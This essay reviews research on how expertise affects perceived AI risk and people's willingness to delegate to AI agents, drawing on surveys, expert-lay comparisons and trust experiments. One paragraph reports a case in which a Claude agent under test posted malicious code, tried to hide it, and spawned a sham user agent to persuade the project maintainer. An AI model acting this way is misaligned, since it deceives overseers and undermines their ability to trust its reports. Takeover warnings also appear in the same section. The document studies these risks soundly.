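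Self-rated expertise doesn't correspond to a particular level of dread either. The Vigilant Realists and the Under-concerned Optimists rated their own expertise about equally, but the Realists dreaded AI about half a point more. Of all the profiles, the Optimists and the Concerned Bystanders dreaded AI the least, and the Bystanders rated themselves the least expert.

The researchers didn't report how IT workers' ratings of AI compared with other workers' ratings. IT workers were more likely to be Vigilant Realists (19%, against 6% of other workers), but most had other profiles. If IT workers and other workers with the same profile rate AI alike, the different mix of profiles would make IT workers' average rating of AI only 0.08 points lower on unknown risk and 0.02 points higher on dread. The real differences could be larger, but the published results don't show that IT workers fear AI less.

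The profiles also overlap a lot. Their average silhouette score, which measures how much closer people are to their own group than to the next one on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.10, so many people could almost as easily have landed in a different profile. Some of the differences may have more to do with temperament than with AI. The Anxious & Uncertain had the highest or joint-highest average dread for nearly every hazard. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), a study of US adults, cites earlier research in which people who found one kind of technology threatening tended to find others threatening too.

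Participants in this study rated their own expertise in cybersecurity, so the study can't show what effect a better understanding of language models would have. The hazard was generative AI, which the researchers described to participants as a technology that creates text, images and videos, and they didn't ask about AI that takes actions.

### What the method predicts for agents

Nobody seems to have asked people to rate AI agents on the dread and unknown scales, so any prediction about dread of agents is an inference from other hazards. Recent studies of agents measure related attitudes. Wheeler and colleagues found that privacy worries did not independently predict how much of a task people wanted to automate. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) describes earlier work that treated risk, motivation, difficulty and trust as influences on delegation. Trust had the strongest correlation with people's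 preferences.

The scales would need some changes first. Several are about death, which is rarely a concern when an agent is tidying a shared drive. A scale for whether the user could undo the damage would be more useful than one for whether an accident would be fatal. It would also make sense to rate each job separately, since the danger depends so much on what the agent can access. Slovic and colleagues did something similar when they divided nuclear power into hazards such as uranium mining and reactor accidents, and they found much the same factors.

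On scales like these, an agent with full authority over the drive could score high on both dimensions. It can delete thousands of files before anyone notices, which makes the risk feel catastrophic and hard to control. The employee also might not notice a missing contract for years, so the harm is delayed and hard to observe.

Technical knowledge should make the agent less mysterious to the employee, but it may not lower the overall unknown-risk score. The score depends on how well experts understand a risk, as well as how well the people exposed to it do. Someone who studies language models will learn how an agent works, which lowers the score, but will also learn that researchers can't fully explain why a model produces a particular output, which raises it. Even if the overall score fell, the Italian results suggest that the employee's sense of danger would hardly change.

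Knowledge of specific failures probably has a larger effect, because it can change how much dread people feel. People who know about prompt injection have a reason to be afraid that others lack, and the attack is frightening because it is invisible and comes from someone else. But they may also know that an agent that cannot send or delete anything can do little harm if an attacker takes it over. They should therefore dread some arrangements more than other people do and some less. A survey question about the risk of "AI agents" in general would average these differences together and might show no effect of knowledge.

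Knowledge may also affect how people react to an accident. Slovic and colleagues argue that accidents alarm people partly because of what they suggest about the future. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody immediately, and Slovic and colleagues expected few if any later deaths, but it transformed the American nuclear industry. If an agent deletes a client's files, someone who doesn't know why may conclude that all agents are dangerous. An engineer who traces the loss to a carelessly granted permission can change the permission and keep using the agent. That would be reasonable if the permission was the cause, but a plausible explanation could also reassure the engineer before it has been confirmed.

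Some evidence suggests that people who study AI know about its risks in general but don't always see them in particular cases. In *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026), students rated their concern about 12 named risks, such as security vulnerabilities, and also judged specific applications, such as a financial adviser that analyses spending and an assistant that manages daily routines. Students in AI-related fields were more aware of the named risks and more willing to adopt AI, but recognised fewer risks in the applications. The researchers call this "risk underappreciation". It could also be good judgement if the students knew that some of those risks were small. The study had no record of actual harm to compare with the students' judgements.

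A mistaken belief about AI can still affect how risky it seems. *人工知能の開発・利用に関するリスク認知調査* (Tanibe, 2026), a Japanese study of how the public perceives AI's risks, found that people who felt familiar with AI were more accepting of how it uses data. People who thought AI makes decisions by following rules worried more about unforeseen risks. That belief describes older software better than it describes language models. A course that corrected it might remove one worry, but students would then have to learn about the less predictable ways language models fail.

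### Feeling in control

People often accept more risk when they feel in control. California State University's *Psychology of Risk Dread Factors*, a teaching handout, gives the usual example that driving feels safer than flying because the driver holds the wheel, although driving is far more dangerous. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that people thought they had more control over the risks of cars than of commercial flights (4.41 against 2.68 out of 7) and dreaded cars less (2.56 against 4.49). Contrary to the handout's example, though, people rated cars as riskier, at 50 against 34 on a scale where the safest hazard gets 10. A sense of control seems to make a danger easier to tolerate, even when people know that it is large.

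With agents, too, people could feel in control without being any safer. An employee who approves every deletion may feel in control, but the approvals reduce the risk only if the employee reads them. A stop button gives a similar feeling, but it is useless if the agent finishes before anyone presses it. A backup limits the damage far more, though it probably gives people less of a feeling of control. Engineers may be especially prone to this mistake if they configure the agent themselves. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), 21 people judged household robots that different people had programmed or operated. They felt more in control when they could program the robot themselves, and a third party's involvement reduced that feeling more than the robot's autonomy did. If this carries over to agents, an engineer who wrote an agent's instructions will feel more in control than a colleague who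 got the same instructions from a supplier, although the agent can do just as much harm.

People seem to care about control for its own sake too. The 21 participants gave control more weight as a task became riskier. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students who used a general-purpose agent were unhappy when it did things they wouldn't have authorised, rather than when it made mistakes. This suggests that some users will hold back authority even from an agent they expect to do the job well.

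Feeling in control may also explain why technical people think they are less at risk than others. Carbone and colleagues asked workers to rate their risk from cybersecurity threats compared with people of the same age and IT expertise. The average answer was −1.12 among IT workers and −0.56 among the others, where −1 means "less at risk" and 0 means "equally at risk". Psychologists call this optimism bias. IT workers' training doesn't justify their rating, because the question compared them with people of equal expertise. Most of them can't be much safer than their equals, unless the survey recruited unusually careful people.

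Carbone and colleagues suggest that technical competence gives people an illusion of control, which could make them complacent. They also report that optimists have slightly worse security habits, but their data seem to show the opposite. Optimists have negative scores on their scale, so unless the researchers reversed it for the analysis, the coefficient of −0.15 means that optimists reported better habits. The averages are consistent with that reading. IT workers were more optimistic than other workers and also scored higher for habits such as checking where a link leads before clicking it (4.03 against 3.63 out of 5). Some of the IT workers' confidence may therefore be justified, though the study relied on workers' own reports of how careful they were.

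## Where AI specialists and the public disagree

If understanding AI changes how risky it seems, the effect should be easiest to see in people who study AI for a living. On average, these specialists see less risk in AI than the public does and expect more good from it. These differences don't establish that technical understanding makes people readier to give an AI agent authority, because specialists also differ from the public in their jobs, age and sex, and researchers have hardly ever asked them how much they would let an agent do. Psychologists had the same trouble separating the effect of knowledge from those of job, age and sex decades ago, when they compared experts with lay people on older hazards.

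### Fifteen experts and thirty hazards

In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared how four groups rated the same 30 hazards: League of Women Voters members, students, members of the Active Club (a community service organisation), and risk experts. The experts rated electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays as riskier than the other groups did, and nuclear power, police work and mountain climbing as much less risky.

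The researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the hazards. The experts' average ratings followed these estimates so closely that the researchers concluded experts took risk to mean annual deaths. Lay people's ratings followed the estimates only moderately. For nuclear power, much of the difference came from how many deaths lay people feared in a bad year. Almost 40% of respondents gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, and over 25% gave answers that implied at least 100,000. An official study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against it in any year.

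Experts and lay people largely agreed on what the hazards were like, including nuclear power, but disagreed on whether being dreadful or uncontrollable makes something risky. All four groups gave similar average ratings on nine scales, including dread, control and newness. Lay people's judgements of risk went along with those ratings, while the experts' judgements were unrelated to any of the nine. Lay people also disagreed with each other about the risk of nuclear power, which the students and League members ranked first and the Active Club ranked eighth.

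Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with lay people and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or better, although both claims had become received wisdom. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, the two groups also differed in social and demographic characteristics linked to how people judge risk, so those studies couldn't isolate the effect of expertise.

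According to *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002), only one of the earlier studies, by Slovic and colleagues, had tested whether experts judge the size of risks more accurately than lay people. That study had just 15 experts, from mixed backgrounds, and asked about "risk", which people can take to mean more than deaths. Wright and colleagues instead asked insurance underwriters and university students to estimate how often people die from various conditions. The underwriters did slightly better on several measures. Both groups ranked the conditions well, but they overestimated the chance of dying from a condition and underestimated how much deadlier some conditions are than others.

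Underwriters should have had a large advantage, because they judge this kind of risk at work and can check their judgments against mortality statistics. AI specialists have no comparable feedback when they judge how AI will affect society over ten years. Their opinions may be better informed than the public's, but disagreement alone doesn't show that the specialists are right.

### Seventy-one possible futures

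The most detailed comparison of specialist and public views on AI is *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 119 academics who work on AI, most of them in Germany, and 1,100 members of the German public. Each person rated 15 scenarios picked at random from a list of 71, which ranged from AI creating many jobs to AI destroying humanity. They rated how likely each scenario was within ten years, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The researchers converted the answers from a six-point scale to one that runs from −100% to +100%.

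| Average rating | AI academics | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25% | 13% |
| Risk | 19% | 35% |
| Benefit | 15% | −5% |
| Overall value | −4% | −20% |

The academics saw less risk and more benefit than the public did, but their overall verdict was still slightly negative. The 15-point difference in risk is also smaller than it looks, because neighbouring answers on the original scale are 40 points apart after the conversion. Judging by the published test statistic, a randomly chosen academic would see less risk than a randomly chosen member of the public roughly 64% of the time.

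Brauner and colleagues then estimated how much risk and benefit each counted towards people's overall verdicts:

academics: value = −0.10 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit

public: value = −0.04 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

If two academics expect the same benefit from AI but one sees 50 points more risk, the more worried one should rate AI about 10 points lower overall. Between two members of the public, the difference should be about 18 points. The researchers conclude that experts give risk less weight than the public does.

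An analysis in their appendix, which compares scenarios instead of people, makes that conclusion doubtful. The academics marked down risky uses of AI about as much as the public did. When one scenario seemed 50 points riskier than another with the same benefit, the academics rated it 24 points lower and the public 25. Risk counted for less among academics only in the comparison between people, where their general tendency to see risk was a weaker guide to their overall opinion of AI than it was for the public. The comparison of scenarios seems more relevant to delegation, because people mostly decide job by job what an agent may do.

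The academics' ratings also varied more from one scenario to the next. They saw less risk than the public in AI that flies planes, but more in AI that watches how people behave in public (62% against the public's 46%), writes news by itself (70% against 50%) or favours certain groups of people (62% against 38%). The public thought the most extreme scenarios were far more likely than the academics did. On the likelihood scale, the public rated AI that humans can no longer control at 18% and AI that destroys humanity at −20%, while the academics rated them at −24% and −76%.

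The journal version of *Charting the AI perception gap* came out in April 2026, but participants gave these ratings in early 2023, as Petrova (2026) points out in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*. ChatGPT had been released only a few months earlier.

### Different hopes, similar worries

The gap between experts' and the public's hopes for AI is wider in the United States. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) draws on surveys of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 experts between August and October 2024. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. In addition, 47% of experts were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public.

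Experts and the public were much more alike in their worries. About the same share of each group was highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI (70% of experts and 66% of the public) and about biased decisions (55% of each). Most people in both groups worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. The public was much more worried about job losses (56% against 25%), but experts did not expect smaller losses in every occupation. They were almost twice as likely as the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers.

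"Expert" here means someone whose work relates to AI and who had written for or presented at one of 21 AI conferences. Some of the conferences were about policy, social science or ethics, so a person could qualify without knowing much about how a language model works. The experts' answers represent only those who replied, because nobody has the reliable figures on the whole profession needed to weight the answers.

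A newer survey, Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), doesn't update the comparison between specialists and the public because it has no expert group. About half of the 5,023 adults questioned in June 2025 thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively.

### Why specialists might see less risk

Part of the gap exists because most AI specialists are men, and men tend to be more positive about AI. In the survey by McClain and colleagues, 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The figure for all experts was 56%, which implies that roughly three-quarters of them were men. With equal numbers of men and women, about 50% would have been positive, and the gap with the public would have been about 33 points instead of 39. Sex therefore explains perhaps a sixth of the gap.

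The German study's published averages don't allow the same calculation, though its groups were just as different. Men made up 78% of the academics and 48% of the public, and the median ages were 36.5 and 51. Brauner and colleagues compared the groups without adjusting for gender or age.

Specialists also have different things at stake. Respondents to the German survey rated risk "for yourself personally", and an AI academic may be right to feel safer than most people. The academics rated the risk of AI threatening their own professional future at −13%, while the public rated the risk to theirs at 15%. In the American survey, 76% of experts and 24% of the public expected AI to benefit them personally. Specialists' answers about themselves can be accurate but still be weak evidence of how dangerous AI is for everyone else.

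Experts' trust in AI companies also seems to depend on where they work. Among American experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those who worked for companies. Working for a company may make people trust the industry, but people who distrust the industry may also choose not to work in it.

Self-selection also affects the profession as a whole. People who expect AI to do good are presumably more likely to make a career of it, although some enter the field because it frightens them. How much this affects specialists' views isn't known, but self-selection can have a very large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event began, the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanently disempower people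 was about 50%. The median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5%. The wording was slightly different and AI had advanced a lot in between, but the main reason for the gap is probably that people who already worry about extinction go to events about it.

The two groups may also mean different things by "risk", as they did with nuclear power. An academic might think about how often a system fails, while a layperson might think about who controls it and what happens to people it treats unfairly. Slovic and colleagues could compare people's ratings with death rates for most of the 30 hazards, but no such figures exist for AI that makes political decisions. Brauner and colleagues cite a nanotechnology study of 375 lay people and 46 experts, in which the difference in perceived risk reflected values as well as knowledge.

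Knowledge probably still explains some of the difference. The academics saw more risk than the public in surveillance and bias, which AI researchers have studied for years, and less in automated flying. If they were just keener on AI, they would have seen less risk in nearly everything. It's hard to be sure, because academics may also care more about privacy and discrimination than the average person does. Knowing more also doesn't always go with seeing less risk among the general public. One study that Brauner and colleagues review found that people who knew more about ChatGPT thought AI was riskier. None of these researchers followed the same people as they learned about AI, which would be the best way to separate knowledge from everything else that makes someone a specialist.

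### How far specialists disagree with each other

The average specialist is less worried than the average member of the public, but some specialists are among the most worried people. The 2023 survey covered 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 answered the version of the question about extinction or permanent disempowerment quoted above. Their median answer was 5% but their mean was 16.2%, which implies that a minority gave very high probabilities. The median doesn't seem to depend much on the question's wording. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey, it was 5% for three of the four versions and 10% for the other.

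A more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers nearer and smaller disasters. In it, 272 experts from several countries judged 24 kinds of risk. They thought 18 of these each have a more than 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as usual. They thought five still would with practical precautions, including cyberattacks and weapons, and the concentration of power. These figures don't contradict the 5% in the earlier survey, because a catastrophe here could mean a financial loss of $100 billion, which is far less severe than extinction.

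The experts mostly agreed that the expected harm was "substantial", but they differed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes were. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that one reason is the lack of any historical record for risks such as misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its makers didn't intend. More technical knowledge may do little to settle such a disagreement.

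Paul Christiano has deep technical knowledge of AI and is greatly alarmed by it. He helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, according to *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026). At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals of their own and "call the shots", and a person trying to stop them would have as little chance as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

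Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year alone at about 10%. That is about twice the probability that the median researcher in the 2023 survey gave to extinction or permanent disempowerment with no deadline. A takeover isn't quite the same as either of those outcomes, and many of the researchers may have raised their estimates since 2023. Even so, two people who both understand how language models work can disagree widely about how dangerous they are.

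Geoffrey Hinton, known for his work on neural networks, told the same audience that superintelligence is closer than he had believed and that nobody knows how to control it. He compared people supervising such a system to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult.

Some of Christiano's worries concern agents that already exist. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, recounts his example of a Claude agent that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and then had to get past the person who maintained the project. It tried to hide what it had done and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable. People who know of this case have a good reason not to rely on an agent's own account of its work, or on a colleague's endorsement that the agent could have faked.

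### Optimism about AI and authority for agents

People's forecasts for society are poor evidence of how much authority they would give an agent. A specialist who expects AI to transform medicine might still not let an agent send an email unchecked, and someone who fears an AI takeover might let one tidy a shared drive because the task hardly affects that risk. Some of the 71 German scenarios are better evidence because they describe AI that decides or acts without a person.

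| In ten years, AI … | Risk, academics | Risk, public | Value, academics | Value, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| supports me as a helper in my tasks | −35% | 2% | 60% | 18% |
| drives cars independently | −11% | 36% | 50% | 4% |
| takes off, flies and lands planes by itself | −13% | 37% | 44% | −7% |
| decides on medical treatments | 13% | 46% | 39% | −15% |
| makes independent decisions that affect our lives | 50% | 53% | −6% | −29% |
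| administers justice in legal matters | 40% | 65% | −12% | −43% |
| decides on hiring, promotions and dismissals | 56% | 58% | −22% | −46% |
| makes political decisions | 55% | 63% | −29% | −50% |

The academics liked the idea of AI driving, flying planes or choosing medical treatments, all of which involve a lot of authority. They disliked AI judging court cases, dismissing staff or making political decisions. Tully and colleagues found a similar split among people with high AI literacy scores, and the same two explanations are possible here: verdicts and dismissals seem to need human qualities, and it is harder to check whether they were right than whether a plane landed safely.

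Both the academics and the public viewed AI much more favorably as a helper than as something that makes independent decisions about their lives. The gap was 65 points for the academics and 46 for the public. The academics may draw a sharper line between help and authority, but each of them rated 15 scenarios, so only about 25 rated any one scenario. Each of their averages could therefore be off by up to about 25 points either way. That is too much uncertainty to tell whether the two gaps really differ, but the academics' preference for a helper is too large for it to explain.

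Other evidence also suggests specialists want to stay in charge. In the survey by McClain and colleagues, experts were more than three times as likely as the public to expect AI to be good for the country, but 57% of them wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, compared with 55% of the public. Brauner and colleagues describe interviews with 20 American AI experts and 25 members of the public, in which both groups widely supported human oversight, especially in high-stakes areas such as healthcare.

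Only one of these comparisons is about agents. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about tasks that they did in their own jobs. They also asked 52 AI experts, all of them researchers or practitioners with experience of developing agents, to rate the same 844 tasks. Both groups used a five-level scale of human involvement:

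- H1: the agent handles the task entirely on its own.
- H2: the agent needs minimal human input to do its best work.
- H3: the agent and the person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the agent needs human input to complete the task.
- H5: the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

Workers and experts chose the same level of human involvement for 26.9% of the tasks. Workers chose more involvement than experts did for 47.5%, and experts chose more for the remaining 26% or so. In 16 of the 104 occupations, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents, experts most often chose H1, the level at which AI does the task without human involvement.

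Shao and colleagues asked the experts what agents could feasibly do, based on their knowledge of existing systems, but not how much of their own work they would hand over. The answers therefore don't show that AI experts are more willing to delegate. An engineer can believe that an agent could book a complicated trip by itself and still want to see the itinerary before it pays.

The workers' answers are also ambiguous. The researchers treat them as the level of involvement that workers want, but the question was how much collaboration would be "needed" to complete the task effectively. Workers separately rated how much they wanted an AI system to do a task for them completely, and their average rating was above the midpoint of the scale for 46.1% of tasks. So workers were often willing, at least in principle, to hand over a whole task, even though they generally saw more need for human help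 than the experts did.

The experts knew more about agents than the workers did, but less about the tasks. A travel agent knows which airline won't honour a connection if the first flight is late, and may choose H4 for that reason, whereas an AI expert may not know about the problem. The travel agent could also lose their job to AI. Of the workers who expressed fears or other negative feelings about AI in their work, 45% didn't trust its accuracy or reliability and 23% were afraid that it would replace them. Any of these differences could explain the gap between the two groups, and Shao and colleagues can't separate their effects.

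The experts also agreed only moderately with each other. At least two of them rated each task. Even after extra reviews of the tasks on which they differed most, their agreement on human involvement was 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their ratings describe agents as they were in early 2025, and specialists would probably put more tasks at H1 now.

Another limit of the scale is that it measures how much a person contributes, not how much authority they give the agent. Suppose a records manager spends an hour explaining to an agent which contracts the company must keep, then lets it delete everything else without asking. The manager has contributed a lot but has still given the agent full authority. A colleague who explains nothing but approves each deletion has contributed less knowledge and given away almost no authority. To find out which a specialist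 would do, researchers would have to ask about permissions and approvals, as some have begun to do in surveys of software developers.

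## From beliefs about an agent's ability to the decision to delegate

An employee deciding whether to let an agent clean up a shared drive has to guess how well it would do the job. Most people base that guess mainly on a few things they have seen AI do. In experiments, they tend to generalise from such cases as if the AI were a person, and they change their minds slowly. People who think an AI system is capable are more likely to delegate to it, but many hold back for reasons mostly unrelated to its ability.

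### Judging AI by what people find hard

If a colleague can solve a difficult equation, they can almost certainly add. If they can't add, the equation is probably beyond them. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people reason about AI in the same way, a habit they call human projection. In their model, people assume that an AI system has a single level of ability. Success on a hard task is then strong evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy one is strong evidence of low ability. People also judge what is hard for AI partly by what is hard for humans:

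perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

Here λ is the degree of projection, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

In one study, researchers took 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 (August 2023 version) got 82% right, and its success hardly depended on how hard people found the problem. The researchers paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's performance as accurately as they could. The average prediction, 80%, was about right, but people expected ChatGPT to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and 65% of the hardest, so they overrated it on easy problems and underrated it on hard ones. Their predictions were almost useless for telling which problems it would get wrong.

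Projection isn't always a mistake, though. When the researchers also tested Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, its success rate fell by about 0.3 percentage points for each extra point of human difficulty, almost exactly the slope that people had predicted for ChatGPT.

In the next part of the experiment, each person predicted whether ChatGPT would solve a hard problem, saw how it had done on a different problem, and predicted again. The published regressions imply that, for two problems whose human failure rates differ by 70 points, failing the easier one lowered people's predictions by about 5 points more than failing the harder one. Solving the harder one raised predictions by about 11 points more than solving the easier one. Difficulty therefore affected trust about twice as much when ChatGPT succeeded as when it failed. This may be partly because the problem people were predicting was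 always hard, so success on another hard problem was evidence from a more similar task.

An employee could make either error with the shared drive. After watching an agent miscount the files in a folder, they may decide too quickly that it can't tell a contract from a draft. They may also be too quick to assume that it can follow a simple rule about which folders to leave alone because they have seen it summarise a complicated contract.

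Projection also affected people who were choosing a real product. Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website, picks its replies from a stock of answers that people have checked, so its typical mistake is to answer the wrong question. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and prospective parents three of its useful answers and then two useless ones. For half of them, the useless answers were understandable mistakes, such as explaining where to install a car seat when someone had asked which one to buy. The other half saw stranger mistakes, such as advice on brands of baby food in reply to the same question. Afterwards, 49% of the first group and 39% of the second chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, though only about 15 people in the first group and 6 in the second then used it. Other parents had rated the stranger answer in each of the five pairs slightly less useful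 on average, which may justify some of the loss of trust, but the gap remained when the researchers controlled for those ratings.

### When projection leads to bad delegation

In a third experiment, 117 participants delegated maths problems to either a person or an AI system and saw whether each answer was right. After 60 problems, they made a final choice about who should solve ten easy and ten hard problems. People got 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones right, while the AI got 66% of both right.

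| Final choice | Expected correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| People for the easy problems, AI for the hard ones | 14.4 |
| AI for everything | 13.2 |
| People for everything | 10.1 |
| AI for the easy problems, people for the hard ones | 8.9 |

Half the participants used an AI called "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The others used a "black box". Participants with Morgan were more likely to give the AI everything (34% against 15%) and less likely to make the best choice (55% against 73%). An earlier sample of 309 people showed the first difference but not the second, apparently because many of them misjudged which problems people find harder.

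The table also shows that refusing AI altogether led to larger losses than overusing it. In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, refusal can also last, because someone who never delegates never sees how the AI performs, so nothing corrects their low opinion of it.

### What knowledge of models might correct

Someone who knows how a language model works can predict its failures on other grounds. A model processes text in chunks called tokens. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives the example of "strawberry", which might reach a model as "str", "aw" and "berry". A model may miscount the r's because its input doesn't contain separate letters. This mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning, and it reveals very little about whether the model can understand a contract. A single success doesn't prove that a model has an ability, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a single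 failure doesn't prove that it lacks one, because the result can depend on the format of the prompt or the length of the input.

Knowing how developers train models should also help people predict what a model can do. A model is more likely to succeed at tasks that resemble its training text, however hard people find them. Dreyfuss and Raux's benchmark for good predictions is a person who knows this and ignores how hard a task is for people.

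That would be a poor rule for many other tasks. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether models could predict the results of scientific experiments. The models were more accurate on questions that people rated as easier, and people's ratings were a better guide to accuracy than the models' own. *CogToM* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people think and feel. Models mostly did better on the kinds of question that human experts agreed about, but they scored below 30% on some kinds where the experts always agreed. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), 23 models averaged 100% on addition but struggled to count the zeros in a large grid.

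People therefore need to know when a task's difficulty for humans is a poor guide to its difficulty for an AI, and they can't learn this from a definition of a language model. This knowledge also goes out of date. A model on its own may miscount the letters in a word, but an agent that can run code can count them with a one-line program.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of how people generalise from a model's right and wrong answers, across 79 tasks. They found that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 can do worse on the questions people choose to use them for. People have more reason to trust a more capable model, but it may still fail where they don't expect it to.

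Dreyfuss and Raux suggest training users to project less and adding disclaimers about what an AI system is good at, but they tested neither. They asked participants how familiar they were with AI, but used the answers only as a control variable. Only 24% of the people whose changes of mind they studied said they had ever interacted with AI, and more experienced users might project less. The black box comes closest to a test and suggests that people can stop projecting. But participants learned nothing from it about how models work, so it can't show whether technical knowledge would have the same effect.

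### How quickly people change their minds

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tracked both people's beliefs about an AI's ability and their decisions to delegate to it. They gave 240 US adults three tasks in random order, which were spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time. Good performance earned a bonus. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

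This delegation gave the AI a little authority, because its answer was final and no one checked it. But unlike a wrongly deleted contract, a wrong answer cost people only part of their bonus, and they found out about it immediately.

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which each new result should change a belief. In this experiment the formula was:

change in belief = (result − current belief) ÷ (*n*₀ + *t*)

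The result is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *t* is the number of answers seen so far, including this one. The number *n*₀ is how firmly the person held their starting belief, expressed as a number of imaginary earlier answers. The researchers worked out *n*₀ by asking people, before each task, what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one.

Suppose an employee thinks an agent has a 70% chance of filing a document correctly, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already watched it file nine documents. If the agent gets the first one wrong, Bayes' rule changes the belief by (0 − 0.70) ÷ (9 + 1) = −0.07, to 63%. Participants moved only about 0.52 times as far, so an employee who reacted like them would still be at about 66%. If the agent got only three of the first ten right, Bayes' rule would give 49%, but that employee would still be at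 about 59%.

The real shortfall may be smaller, because *n*₀ comes from people's guesses about their own future opinions. Those guesses are probably noisy, and noise in the predicted changes would make people look less responsive than they are. Looser rules for excluding inconsistent guesses gave similar figures, from 0.47 to 0.49, but they don't remove the noise.

Slow updating can be consistent with the finding that people lose too much trust in AI after it fails an easy task. Dreyfuss and Raux compared failures with each other and didn't measure whether people reacted too strongly overall. People may react too little to most evidence while still reacting more to an easy failure than to an equally informative hard one.

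### Belief, confidence and AI literacy

People in this experiment delegated more when they thought the AI was more accurate. By the published estimates, someone who delegated half the time would do so about 55% of the time if they rated the AI 10 points higher, and 68% if they rated it 40 points higher. People delegated less when they were more confident in their own ability. With the same opinion of the AI, 10 points more confidence would reduce delegation from 50% to about 46%.

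These effects are clear but gradual. If everyone always chose whoever seemed more likely to be right, a small change in belief would often reverse the decision. Averaging over people with different habits makes the relationship between belief and delegation look more gradual than it is for any one person, but people also seem to have based their choices on things other than accuracy, even though the task paid them for being right.

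Biswas and colleagues found no reliable relation between AI literacy and delegation. They measured literacy with MAILS, a questionnaire on which people rate their own abilities, so the result concerns self-rated knowledge. Their statistical model also controlled for people's beliefs about the AI's accuracy. Like Wheeler and colleagues' analysis, it therefore leaves out any effect that knowledge has on delegation by changing those beliefs.

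Before seeing any results in a task, people who felt more knowledgeable about AI rated it slightly more accurate, by 2.3 points for each extra point on the questionnaire. Based on the estimated effect of belief on delegation, a 2.3-point increase would raise delegation from 50% to only about 51%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that people who feel knowledgeable about AI delegate much more or less than others, though it can't show what people with higher test scores would do.

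Opinions also seemed to carry over between tasks. The order of the tasks was random, and people's starting beliefs were about 5 points higher after a task with 90% accuracy than after one with 30%. People who finished one task with a belief 10 points higher also started the next about 3 points higher, but this could just reflect some people's general optimism about AI, because the link disappeared when the researchers compared each person only with themselves. This carryover may lead people to trust an agent slightly too much with a shared drive because it drafts good emails.

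### Founders who agree about ability but not about delegation

In the Harvard Business School working paper *Delegating to AI*, Colaiacovo and Koning (2026) separated beliefs from willingness to delegate more directly. They asked 199 founders of North American technology startups how often AI could handle customer-service enquiries as well as a skilled person. The founders also said how likely they would be to delegate that work to a person alone, to a person working with AI, and to AI alone. They were then randomly assigned to see either optimistic or pessimistic information about AI's performance in customer service.

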